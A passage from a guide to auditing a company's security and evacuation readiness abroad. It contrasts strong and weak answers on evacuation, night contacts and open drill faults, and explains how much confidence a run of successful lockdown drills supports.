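| How many staff and relatives can leave by two routes? | Everyone who wants to go, including contractors | The company counts only foreign managers |
| Who in the home government answers at night? | A named office that answered the last test call | A general enquiries number |
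| How many faults from earlier drills are still open? | A few, each with an owner and a date | None, because no drill has ever found a fault |

Outsiders should also ask how many drills a claim of success is based on. If a site locks correctly in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes out of 30, the upper limit is about 10%. These limits assume that the drills resemble a real attack, so ten unannounced drills, some of them at night, are better evidence than 30 on weekday mornings. The auditor should choose the dates and restart the count whenever the company changes the locking software.
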